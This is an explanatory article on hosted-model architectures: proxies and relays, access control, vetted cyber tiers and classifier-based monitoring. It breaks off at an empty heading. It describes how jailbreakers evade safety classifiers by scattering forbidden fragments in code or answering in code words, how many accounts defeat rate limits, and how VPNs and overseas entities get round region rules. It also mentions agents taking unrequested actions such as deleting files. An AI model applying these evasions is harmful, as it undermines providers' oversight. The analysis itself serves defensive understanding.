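# Model-as-a-service architectures: access control, monitoring and the risks of proxy layers

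## What happens to a request sent to a hosted model?

Model-as-a-service means offering a machine-learning model as a hosted service that customers query over a network. Customers never receive the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone with suitable hardware could use to run it. The provider is the company that runs the model and is responsible for its official service. Programs reach the service through an application programming interface (API), a defined format for requests and answers. They present an API key, a secret string that grants access to whoever holds it. Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or a piece of a longer one, and providers usually bill by the token.

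Many requests pass through one or more proxies between the customer's program and the model. A proxy is a server that receives a request, decrypts it and forwards it over a second connection. A gateway is a proxy that an organisation runs for its own users or applications. A relay is a proxy through which a third party sells access to other companies' models; research papers also call it a "router" or "shadow API". According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a growing share of the traffic from AI agents now passes through at least one proxy.

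### Hosting a model or handing it over

A developer that hosts a model keeps the weights, so it can update the model, restrict who uses it and for what, observe the requests, and withdraw the model altogether. If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone who downloads them can run, copy, share and retrain the model, and the developer can't take it back. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) bases an argument about safety on this difference. Structured access means a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user that prevents harmful use and stops the user from escaping the restrictions by modifying or rebuilding the system.

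Shevlane treats a model's weights as both information, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool, which they can use. Shevlane argues that a developer cannot allow good uses and prevent bad ones by disclosing only part of the information, because a user either knows too little to run the model or enough to do anything with it. Microsoft researchers tried partial disclosure with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They released the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate text, so users could not run it unless they found substitute code online, after which they could use it without restriction. A developer can avoid this problem by letting people use the model without giving them the weights, which makes it possible to allow some uses and block others.

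Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered through an API. OpenAI classed some uses as generally safe, such as extracting keywords, and forbade others, such as spam. It judged a middle group, such as writing social media posts, case by case. It could enforce these rules and change them later because it saw the requests and could block accounts. Developers can build some controls into software that runs on the user's own machine, such as licence keys or weights that stop working properly after tampering, but they cannot watch what happens on that machine.

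Shevlane considers the objection that structured access concentrates power in the companies that host the models, which have a commercial interest in the outcome. Shevlane replies that open release lets each user use the technology freely but gives nobody a say over how others use it. Shared control would need governments or independent bodies to set terms for the host. This is a fair point about open release, but it doesn't answer the objection where no such body exists.

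The argument also depends on the developer being able to tell users apart. Proxies routinely send many people's requests through one account. If a thousand people share an account this way, the developer can close it, but can't tell from the API key alone which of them misused the model.

### From prediction services to gateways

Companies were already offering hosted models before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Google Cloud's Vision API, for example, offered image recognition, including a face recognition feature that worked only on certain celebrities and only for customers Google approved. Companies that deployed their own models used model servers such as TensorFlow Serving, programs that load a model and answer requests for predictions. Engineers put proxies in front of these servers mainly to save money. *MLProxy* (Mahmoudi and Khazaei, 2022) describes a proxy that collects incoming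 requests into a batch, because many models can process ten inputs together much faster than one at a time. The proxy sends the batch when it is full or when waiting longer would make the oldest request late. If the target is 500 milliseconds, the batch should take 300, and the oldest request has already waited 50, the proxy can wait another 150. In tests, this method cut hosting costs by up to 92% and the number of missed response-time targets by up to 99%.

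That proxy stood in front of its owner's own models. The work of proxies changed with commercial language models, because customers wanted to use several providers whose APIs had different formats. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, accepts requests in OpenAI's format and translates them for more than 100 providers. One API and its offshoot New API are similar open-source programs. Fu and colleagues counted about 40,000 GitHub stars for LiteLLM and over 240 million downloads of its packaged image. New API had 25,400 stars and 1.25 million downloads. Automated systems download the same image repeatedly, so these figures show wide use but not the number of users. Providers have since begun to offer gateways too, and Anthropic now ships one inside Claude Code, its coding agent.

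### Where the encryption ends

Transport layer security (TLS) is the encryption behind the padlock in a web browser. When a program opens a TLS connection, the server presents a certificate for its domain name and the two sides agree on fresh keys. After that, anyone who intercepts the traffic between them sees only encrypted data. The protection covers only that connection. TLS termination is the point where the connection ends and its content becomes readable.

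When a request goes through a proxy, the client's connection ends at the proxy, which opens a separate connection to the provider. Even if both connections are secure, the full request and the full answer exist as readable text inside the proxy. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that such a server is meant to work this way. Nobody has broken any encryption, and the client received a valid certificate for the address it requested, the proxy's, so its software has no reason to raise an alarm.

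A related practice is TLS inspection, in which an organisation decrypts, examines and re-encrypts traffic at its own border. The US National Security Agency considered it risky enough to publish guidance, which CISA, the country's civilian cybersecurity agency, shared in *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019). In TLS inspection, the client addresses a server other than the proxy, so the organisation must usually install its own certificate on staff machines to avoid warnings. The customer of a gateway or relay needs no special certificate because they enter the proxy's address in the settings.

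An intermediary can also carry traffic without reading it. The 1996 HTTP specification, reproduced in Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia, calls this a tunnel, "a blind relay between two connections". Many office networks have one, though it is often confusingly called a proxy. A tunnel could not do a gateway's job, because the API key and the model name are inside the encrypted stream, which a gateway has to decrypt to exchange the key, choose a destination and count tokens.

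A relay may also buy from another relay. A request then crosses three encrypted connections, and both relays and the provider can read it. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the final answer may then reveal a fault without showing which intermediary caused it.

### One request, hop by hop

In an example from Xie and colleagues, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing build. The agent is a program on the developer's machine that sends the task to a model and carries out the tool calls the model returns. A tool call is a structured instruction, such as one to run a command or edit a file.

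The agent first assembles a request containing the model's name, standing instructions, the conversation so far, a list of available tools, and settings. Much of this is the developer's own source code. Anthropic's *Roll out an LLM gateway for your organization* warns that firewalls which scan the request body may let short test messages through but reject real Claude Code sessions, because code can look like an attack. The request also carries headers, which are short labelled fields ahead of the body. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide*, these contain the developer's credential, the API version, the optional features in use, and a session identifier. If the agent has started helper agents, their requests carry identifiers as well. The base address setting determines whether the request goes to Anthropic or to another server.

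In this case the request goes to the employer's gateway, where the first TLS connection ends. LiteLLM's *Life of a Request* lists the steps in a typical gateway. The gateway looks up the developer's key, first in a fast cache and then in a database, and checks that the key is valid and within its budget. It applies rate limits and picks one of the available copies of the model. If the call fails, the gateway tries another copy and can then fall back to a different group of models, so the model that answers may not be the one the developer named. The gateway can also filter content and mask personal data in both requests and responses. It then translates the request into the provider's format if necessary.

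The gateway exchanges the developer's credential for the provider's. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code through a gateway* distinguishes the developer credential, which the gateway issues to each person, from the provider credential, which the gateway holds and uses for all the traffic it forwards. The developer credential works only at the gateway, and the provider credential never reaches the developer's machine. However, if a developer sets the gateway's address but has no gateway credential, Claude Code keeps using the developer's saved Claude login. It sends that login to the gateway, which has to pass it on, and the login is readable there like the rest of the traffic.

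The gateway can log who sent the request, which model answered, how many tokens the exchange used and, if the operator chooses, the full text. It can also alter that text. Anthropic asks gateways to forward the body and certain headers unchanged so that features keep working, but this gives neither side proof that the text arrived intact. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Agent Is Mine* that no provider enforces a cryptographic integrity check between the client and the model.

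The second TLS connection ends at the provider's front end, where the provider can check the credential, apply its own limits and filters, and log the request. The provider sees the organisation's key but may not see the session and agent identifiers, because Anthropic's guide allows a gateway to log them without forwarding them. A provider investigating suspicious requests may therefore need to ask the gateway's operator which employee sent them.

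The model server sits behind the front end. Red Hat, which sells software for hosting models internally, published a design in June 2025 that shows the usual parts: an API gateway, a sign-on service, and an open-source model server called vLLM. In vLLM, one process takes in web requests, an engine process holds the scheduler, and one worker process per graphics processor (GPU) runs the model, so a typical machine with four GPUs has six processes. Ubicloud, a cloud company, describes in its engineering blog how the engine works in a loop. In each round, the scheduler decides which requests get processing time, the workers run the model once, and the results go back to the process that handles web connections. One round may process part of one customer's prompt and add a token to another customer's answer. New requests can join while older ones are still running, which Red Hat says keeps the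 GPUs busy.

At this stage the text has to be readable because the model computes on it. Whoever operates the server could store or alter the text, or load a different model. Structured access relies on this same control, which also leaves the customer dependent on the operator.

The answer is sent back in pieces while the model is still generating it. Claude Code reads these pieces as a series of events and expects them in order, ending with a closing event. If a gateway holds the answer until it is complete, the agent stalls. If a gateway removes the keep-alive signals, a long pause can cause a timeout. Claude Code treats a stream that stops before its closing event as a dropped connection. These checks detect a broken stream, but they would not detect an answer that the gateway had rewritten with all its events in place.

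In the example, the answer includes a tool call to install a software package with the command "npm install lodash". The agent runs the command on the developer's machine and sends the output back in a new request along the same path. A single task can take many such rounds, all of which pass through the gateway. Claude Code's version checks, downloads and safety check on web addresses go directly to Anthropic, so the gateway's log records only model requests.

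### Who runs the proxy, and for whom

The provider sells access and enforces its rules at its own front end, which serves every customer, including those who arrive through someone else's proxy. Large cloud companies also run front ends for models that others developed. For example, customers can reach Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, using that company's account system. An organisation that hosts a freely downloadable model for its staff acts as its own provider. Red Hat, which sells the components for this, recommends it mainly for cost and to keep sensitive data away from outside hosts.

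An organisation's gateway serves employees and internal applications. Anthropic lists the reasons to run one: the provider's key stays on a server, the organisation can attribute usage to a person or team, budgets and audit logs are in one place, and an administrator can change provider without reconfiguring anyone's machine. When an employee leaves, the administrator revokes one credential. However, the organisation has to maintain the gateway. Claude Code gains features with each release, and a gateway that forwards only the fields it recognises will break the new ones. Sessions through a gateway are also ineligible for Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy rules.

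An aggregator is a relay that operates openly and serves the general public. Fu and colleagues count more than 400 models from over 60 providers on OpenRouter, a large aggregator. Its customers need only one account and one request format, and they can switch to another model when one fails or becomes too expensive. Here the proxy belongs to a third company, which both the customer's employer and the provider have to trust.

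A grey-market relay, known in China as a transfer station, resells access to a model without the provider's permission. Customers use relays for low prices, for payment methods that the provider does not accept, or because the provider does not serve their region. Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid relays through the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and through Shopify stores, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Where a relay is listed, how professional its website looks and what it charges do not reliably show whether the seller has permission. Of the 20 relays that Wu and colleagues tested in 2026, ten advertised prices below the official ones and ten charged the same or more, though the sample was not random. Customers can see a relay's answers and their own account records, but usually not what it sends upstream or whose account pays for the request.

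## How does a service decide who may use which model, and how much?

A service makes three checks before it runs a model for a customer. Authentication establishes which account or program is making the request. Authorisation checks whether that account may use the requested model, tool or data. A quota limits how much the account may use. Web services conventionally return a different error code for each failure: 401 for an unrecognised credential, 403 for a valid credential without the necessary permission, and 429 for an account that has used up its allowance. Providers also restrict who can have an account by asking for identity documents and excluding customers from certain countries or with certain owners.

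### Authentication

The simplest credential is the API key, which the server looks up to find the account. A copied key works until someone revokes it, and keys often end up in source code, logs and configuration files where other people can read them.

A signed, short-lived credential limits the damage from theft. Red Hat uses the JSON Web Token format, which is unrelated to the tokens that models read. The user or program first signs in to an identity server, usually through the company's single sign-on. The server writes a short statement of who the holder is and when the credential expires, and signs it with a private key. The gateway checks the signature with the matching public key, so it can detect any change to the statement without storing a secret for each user. A thief can still use a stolen credential, but only until it expires. A credential stolen at a random moment has, on average,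 half its life left, which is three and a half days for a key replaced weekly and half an hour for a credential that lasts an hour.

Providers now require short-lived credentials where misuse would be most serious. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes some safeguards for security professionals, whose organisations must replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, even the program's lowest tier will no longer allow long-lived keys. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation instead, in which an application presents a signed statement from the platform it runs on and receives a short-lived credential, so nobody has to store a permanent key.

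OpenAI requires individuals in its programme for security work to sign in with a physical security key. The device holds a private key that nobody can copy off it. At each sign-in, the website sends a fresh random number and the device signs it, so a stolen password is not enough to get in. Someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account for good, because support staff can't bypass the check.

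A gateway issues its users credentials, which LiteLLM and similar programs call virtual keys, so users never hold the provider's key. A database record links each virtual key to an owner, a team, a list of permitted models, a budget and an expiry date. If a developer publishes a virtual key by mistake, whoever finds it can use it only for those models and up to that budget, and the administrator can revoke it without interrupting anyone else. However, the gateway stores all the provider keys in one place, protected by its own authentication code, and LiteLLM's authentication code has had flaws.

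### Authorisation

Most organisations attach permissions to roles instead of individuals. In Red Hat's design, a role gives its members only the access their work needs. For example, analysts might have access to a small internal model, while developers can also call an expensive commercial one. A gateway can restrict access to tools and data in the same way, so that a customer-service application's key lets it search the product manual but not the payroll.

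A provider can refuse to run a model for a given key, but its authorisation does not cover tool calls in the model's answer. The client carries those out with its own permissions, so the customer's machine or gateway determines which files a command may open.

Providers use several layers of permission for their more dangerous capabilities. To get fewer refusals on security work through OpenAI's API, a customer has to meet four conditions. OpenAI must have approved the organisation. An owner of the organisation must have switched the feature on for a specific project, which is a subdivision with its own keys. The project's administrator can't do this, and the default project is not eligible. The program must use a key from that project, and the request must contain a field that asks for the relaxed treatment. For GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, the request must also come from an approved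 network address. These layers mainly guard against accidents. For example, if a company uses one OpenAI account for both a public chatbot and an internal security team, the chatbot's key does not give it the security team's permissions.

According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, an approved grant applies only in the workspaces, or subdivisions of the developer console, to which the customer assigns it. The two higher tiers of the verification programme also limit the number of people. Every administrator of the organisation counts towards the limit, and if the organisation exceeds it, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number comes down.

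### Rate limits and spending caps

Red Hat's gateway lets administrators set limits by team or by project. A common rule for such limits is the token bucket. Each key has an imaginary bucket that holds at most *B* tokens. The service refills it at *r* tokens per second until it is full, and each request takes out as many tokens as it uses. If the bucket holds too few, the service rejects the request or makes it wait. The bucket contains at most *B* tokens at the start, and the service adds at most *rt* over the next *t* seconds. A key can't spend tokens that were never in the bucket, so the most it can use in time *t* is

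*B* + *rt*.

Suppose the capacity is 60,000 tokens and the refill rate is 1,000 per second. In one minute the key can use at most 60,000 + 1,000 × 60 = 120,000 tokens. In an hour it can use 3.66 million, of which the initial 60,000 make up less than 2%. The capacity therefore limits sudden bursts, and the refill rate limits long-run use. A service cannot know the length of a language model's answer in advance, so it can take out enough tokens for the longest answer the request allows and put back the unused ones afterwards.

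The limit applies to each account, so a person with *N* accounts can use *N*(*B* + *rt*) tokens. With the limits above, ten accounts allow 1.2 million tokens in a minute, and a thousand allow 120 million. The rate limiter rejects none of these requests because each account stays within its own limit. A rate limit therefore restrains a determined user only if extra accounts are hard to get.

Behind a gateway, many people draw on one account, which creates the opposite problem. If 50 developers share the bucket in the example, the gateway can give each of them a smaller one with a capacity of 1,200 and a refill rate of 20 per second. These add up to the organisation's allowance, so nobody can use up a colleague's share, but the shares of inactive developers go unused. An administrator can instead set limits that add up to more than the allowance and accept that requests will sometimes fail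 when everyone is busy.

Rate limits do little to control cost. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, costs $40 per million output tokens. A key with the limits above that used its whole allowance for output would run up about $3,460 in a day and over $100,000 in a month without exceeding its rate limit. Gateways therefore also keep a running total of the spending on each key and block the key when the total reaches a budget.

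### Identity, region and ownership

Identity checks make it harder to collect accounts. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced verification for organisations that use its API. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* reports that the company's reason was that a small minority of developers deliberately broke its usage policies, and that each identity document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, an individual can now verify only one account or organisation, and further attempts may lead to blocked access.

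Some products require a check on the business, some on a person, and some on both. For a business, OpenAI asks for the legal name, the address and, where necessary, a tax or registration number, and may compare them with official records. For a person, it asks for an original government-issued document and sometimes a selfie. It refuses scans, photocopies and digital identity cards. Applicants who fail keep the access they already had.

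Anthropic began identity screening in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. It may ask for a government document and a selfie if it sees signs that someone is using Claude from an unsupported region or reselling access without permission.

Anthropic's eligibility rules cover both location and ownership. People and businesses in unsupported regions, which include China, may not use Claude, and neither may companies elsewhere that are controlled by owners in those regions. Anthropic added the ownership rule in September 2025. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* applies it to any organisation that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. A Singapore subsidiary that is 60% owned by a Chinese company is therefore ineligible, even if all its staff work in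 Singapore. A smaller stake could also count, because majority ownership is only one form of control. One of Anthropic's reasons was that such companies could use its models to advance their own through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

Anthropic's rule against use by organisations under Russian control had been in place since 2025, according to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a 'new' Claude AI ban* (2026), although reports in November 2026 made it look new. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a revised policy that took effect on 12 November, and said that most of the changes clarified existing rules. The day before, Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) reported that the block covered the Claude website, the API and access through cloud platforms.

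The rule is harder to enforce than to write. A network address suggests where a request comes from, but a virtual private network (VPN) can make it appear to come from another country. A request does not show who owns the customer, so the provider has to learn this from company records or from the customer. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, July 2026) described reports that Chinese companies including Ant Group and ByteDance had used overseas entities, cloud services and VPNs to reach Claude. An overseas entity passes the location test, which helps explain why Anthropic also wanted an ownership test.

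### Vetted access to riskier capabilities

A service can give different users different levels of access to the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products that share one underlying model. Fable 5.2 is open to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 is for organisations that apply and pass a review. Anthropic introduced this arrangement in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and described Mythos 5 as the same model as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

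Much of the difference between Fable and Mythos lies in software around the model. Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. It deliberately sets them to block some probably harmless requests, to leave a margin for error. Outside the sensitive areas, the two products perform almost identically. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The two products also have the same prices. A customer's verification status determines which version it gets, so an access-control record is part of what keeps the public from using the model's full cyberattack abilities.

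OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, also has tiers. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced two of them, Blue and Red, in August. The tiers mostly use the same model names but differ in the safeguards OpenAI applies to each request. Customers with Blue approval get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. OpenAI also offers Red customers separate models built for security work, though the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, requires its own approval.

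| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work | Number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Up to 75 |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 |
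| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | Set by the customer's administrator |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Set by the customer's administrator |

Higher tiers require more evidence from applicants. For Defense Access, applicants pass an identity or business check and describe their work, and Anthropic aims to decide in two days. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs proof such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A small firm without these can offer certified staff and either a redacted report or a client reference. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. It also keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default, with some exceptions, to look for misuse.

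Both companies restrict what a vetted customer may pass on. OpenAI forbids customers to resell Daybreak access, put it behind a proxy for outsiders or build it into a product, and refers companies that want to serve others to a partner programme. Anthropic separately approves some outside services, such as managed services, in which the vetted firm's staff use Claude and send the client only finished work they have reviewed, so the client never writes a prompt or sees the model's raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

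### Withdrawing a model from everyone

Because the provider runs the model, it can also cut off access. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known US use of export control powers of this kind in *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5*.

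The order concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An API key does not show its user's nationality, and staff from many countries may use the same company key. More detailed identity records might have allowed a narrower suspension, but only for customers whose requests Anthropic could trace to individuals.

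The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could do the same. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary coding. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

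None of this would have been possible with published weights, because anyone with a copy could have ignored both the order and the new classifier. Here a government set terms for the host, as Shevlane had thought shared control would require, and did so three days after the models' release. The speed of the order does not show that it was justified. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and objected that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process defined by law. The disagreement left customers without either model for more than two weeks.

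### What a credential cannot prove

A service can't tell from a valid API key whether the sender is the customer who received it or someone else who has the key. Short-lived credentials and physical security keys make stolen credentials less useful, but they don't stop an approved user from letting someone else use an open session. A passport and selfie check identifies the person who takes it, but someone else may use the account afterwards.

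Proxies widen this gap because the provider authenticates the proxy, not the people using it. Suppose one approved member of a security team sets up a proxy with the team's credential, and twenty colleagues send requests through it. The provider receives one valid credential from an approved network address, and its count of approved users doesn't change. The proxy could attach a name to each request, but the provider couldn't independently confirm it.

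Providers fill the gap with contracts. Anthropic can remove a customer from its verification programme for serving others without approval, and OpenAI's ban on proxying works the same way. These terms give a provider grounds to close an account once it discovers sharing, but they don't help it detect sharing, and a trade in stolen and resold access depends on going undetected. To detect sharing, the provider has to examine how customers use their accounts.

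### Legitimate users who are turned away

Identity checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. In October 2026, users complained that Anthropic had blocked their accounts after they verified their identity with Russian documents, as Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the cause. Its published rules concern location and ownership, so a Russian passport alone should not disqualify someone who lives in New Zealand.

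Results for holders of Chinese passports were inconsistent. EconoTimes describes one user who passed a check on 31 October and lost the account after a second review on 12 November, while others passed and kept their access. These users' own reports don't show how common such closures are. Anthropic had published no totals for checks or closures by 12 November.

OpenAI's checks have failed in other ways. For individual trusted access, it uses a government document, bank-style identity checks, and signals such as the health of the user's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user reported passing the document check by Persona, OpenAI's verification contractor, but still being refused access by OpenAI. Support staff could not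 say why, and they cannot override a decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has also admitted to a technical error in its verification process, after which it removed the affected users' access and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

The providers reply that vetting lets them offer more. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* concedes that identification will not prevent all misuse, but argues that it reduces the risk enough, together with other safeguards, to make more dangerous capabilities available to more defenders. This defence of the vetted tiers is reasonable, because without them OpenAI might give those capabilities only to a few chosen partners, and an applicant it refuses can still use the ordinary models.

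Closing an ordinary account is harder to defend, because the user loses everything the service offered, including work in progress. The case for identity checks on these accounts depends on how much misuse the checks prevent and how many legitimate users they exclude. A right of appeal to someone who can see the reason for a decision and reverse it would reduce the harm from mistakes without weakening the checks.

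## How is use monitored, and what can the monitor see?

A service can monitor its customers in four ways. It can count what each account uses, screen requests and answers as they pass, search stored traffic, and link accounts that seem to belong to the same person or group. It can count use without any text, but it can search only the text it has kept.

### Metering

Each request leaves a record of the account, key, model, time and number of tokens. The provider adds these records up to produce a bill, and can also use them to detect problems. If a company's key normally uses 2 million tokens a day during office hours, but one Sunday uses 90 million from an unfamiliar network, the provider can raise an alarm without reading any prompts. Comparing each key with its own past use works better than a fixed threshold, which would miss a thief on a small account and constantly trigger false alarms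 on a large one.

Providers still meter use under strict privacy terms. OpenAI, for example, classes billing information and usage statistics as system data, separate from customers' content. However, a careful thief can keep usage within the normal range, and token counts don't show whether the model is writing a school essay or malware.

### Screening requests and answers

Classifiers read the text itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced Anthropic's main design, in which one classifier reads the prompt and another reads the answer. Both are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, refused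 an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased computation by 23.7%.

Attackers then found ways around these classifiers, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two. An attacker can get past the prompt classifier by scattering fragments of a forbidden question through harmless-looking computer code and asking the model to reassemble it. Another method is to have the model answer in riddles or code words, which look innocent to a classifier that checks only the answer. Such attacks also make the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another.

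Anthropic replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. This was harder to fool but used 50% more compute, so Anthropic arranged two classifiers in a cascade. The first reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier, which decides whether to block them. The first uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, and the second reads about a tenth of the traffic. The cascade therefore uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that, so it was the obvious place to save more.

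They replaced it with a linear probe. While a model processes a token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* stands for the activations, *w* and *b* are learned, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for the probe, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Activations never leave the model server, so only the model's operator can use a probe, and a gateway can monitor only the text.

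| Anthropic system | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and clear, but the security gain is less certain because the testers found few serious jailbreaks in any system. They found one in about 198,000 attempts on the final version, compared with between three and four expected at the oldest version's rate. No tester in the bounty programme got detailed answers to all eight test questions from either cascade, although experts outside the programme did so with the earlier one, using automated tools and much effort. The paper compares the final refusal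 rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but the rate for its updated version of the old design was only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new architecture.

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses a cascade with two thresholds. The probe decides cases that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and a larger model examines those in between. Widening the middle band sends more cases to the larger model, which costs more to run.

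OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. Fast classifiers check whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity, and a slower "safety reasoner" then decides whether the answer falls into a forbidden category. For higher-risk uses, classifiers also monitor the model's activations. If these suggest that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the stream to the user while a second classifier checks the content, then blocks the answer or resumes it.

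OpenAI also monitors Astra for actions the user never asked for, such as deleting files. This monitor reads the model's private reasoning as well as its actions, and can pause or end a conversation. It runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before it intervenes.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. These rates come from biology test questions, so they don't apply to everyday traffic, but they show how a stricter system can block more misuse while also refusing more legitimate users.

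Anthropic accepted more false alarms with Fable 5. When a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on the same graduate-level science test fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent testing that triggered the safeguards. A commentary on LessWrong, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, says about 5% of use goes to the weaker model. It defends the policy by arguing that the realistic alternative was to give the public only the weaker model. That is a good argument for releasing Fable 5, but it doesn't help biologists, whose ordinary work resembles what the classifiers are meant to detect. According to Anthropic, the safeguards on Fable 5.1 raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but still more than those on Opus 5.

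### Rare misuse in a large stream

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if misuse is rare. Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day, and one in a million is harmful. Suppose also that its classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

- Harmful requests: 100, of which it flags 99.
- Harmless requests: 99,999,900, of which it flags about 100,000.

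Only about one flag in a thousand is correct. Manually checking a day's flags at three minutes each would take 5,000 hours, which is a day's work for more than 600 people on eight-hour shifts. A provider that suspended every flagged account would penalize users for about a thousand innocent requests for each harmful one.

A second check with the same error rates and independent mistakes would keep 98 of the 99 true flags and only about 100 of the false ones, so roughly half the remaining flags would be correct. In practice the mistakes overlap, because if one classifier wrongly flags a toxicologist's question, another is likely to flag it too. Cunningham and colleagues found less overlap between a probe and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers, which helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked well.

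The provider can also count flags by account. Suppose the 100 million requests come from a million accounts that send 100 each, and that five of these accounts send 20 harmful requests apiece. A harmless account has a 0.015% chance of three or more false flags in a day. If the provider reviews only accounts with at least three flags, it will review about 150 harmless accounts and almost certainly all five harmful ones, few enough for a team to check in a day. The real number of harmless accounts reviewed would be higher, because some people's legitimate work sets off the classifier repeatedly. The method also misses anyone who sends a single harmful request, so the provider still needs to block individual answers.

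### Searching stored traffic

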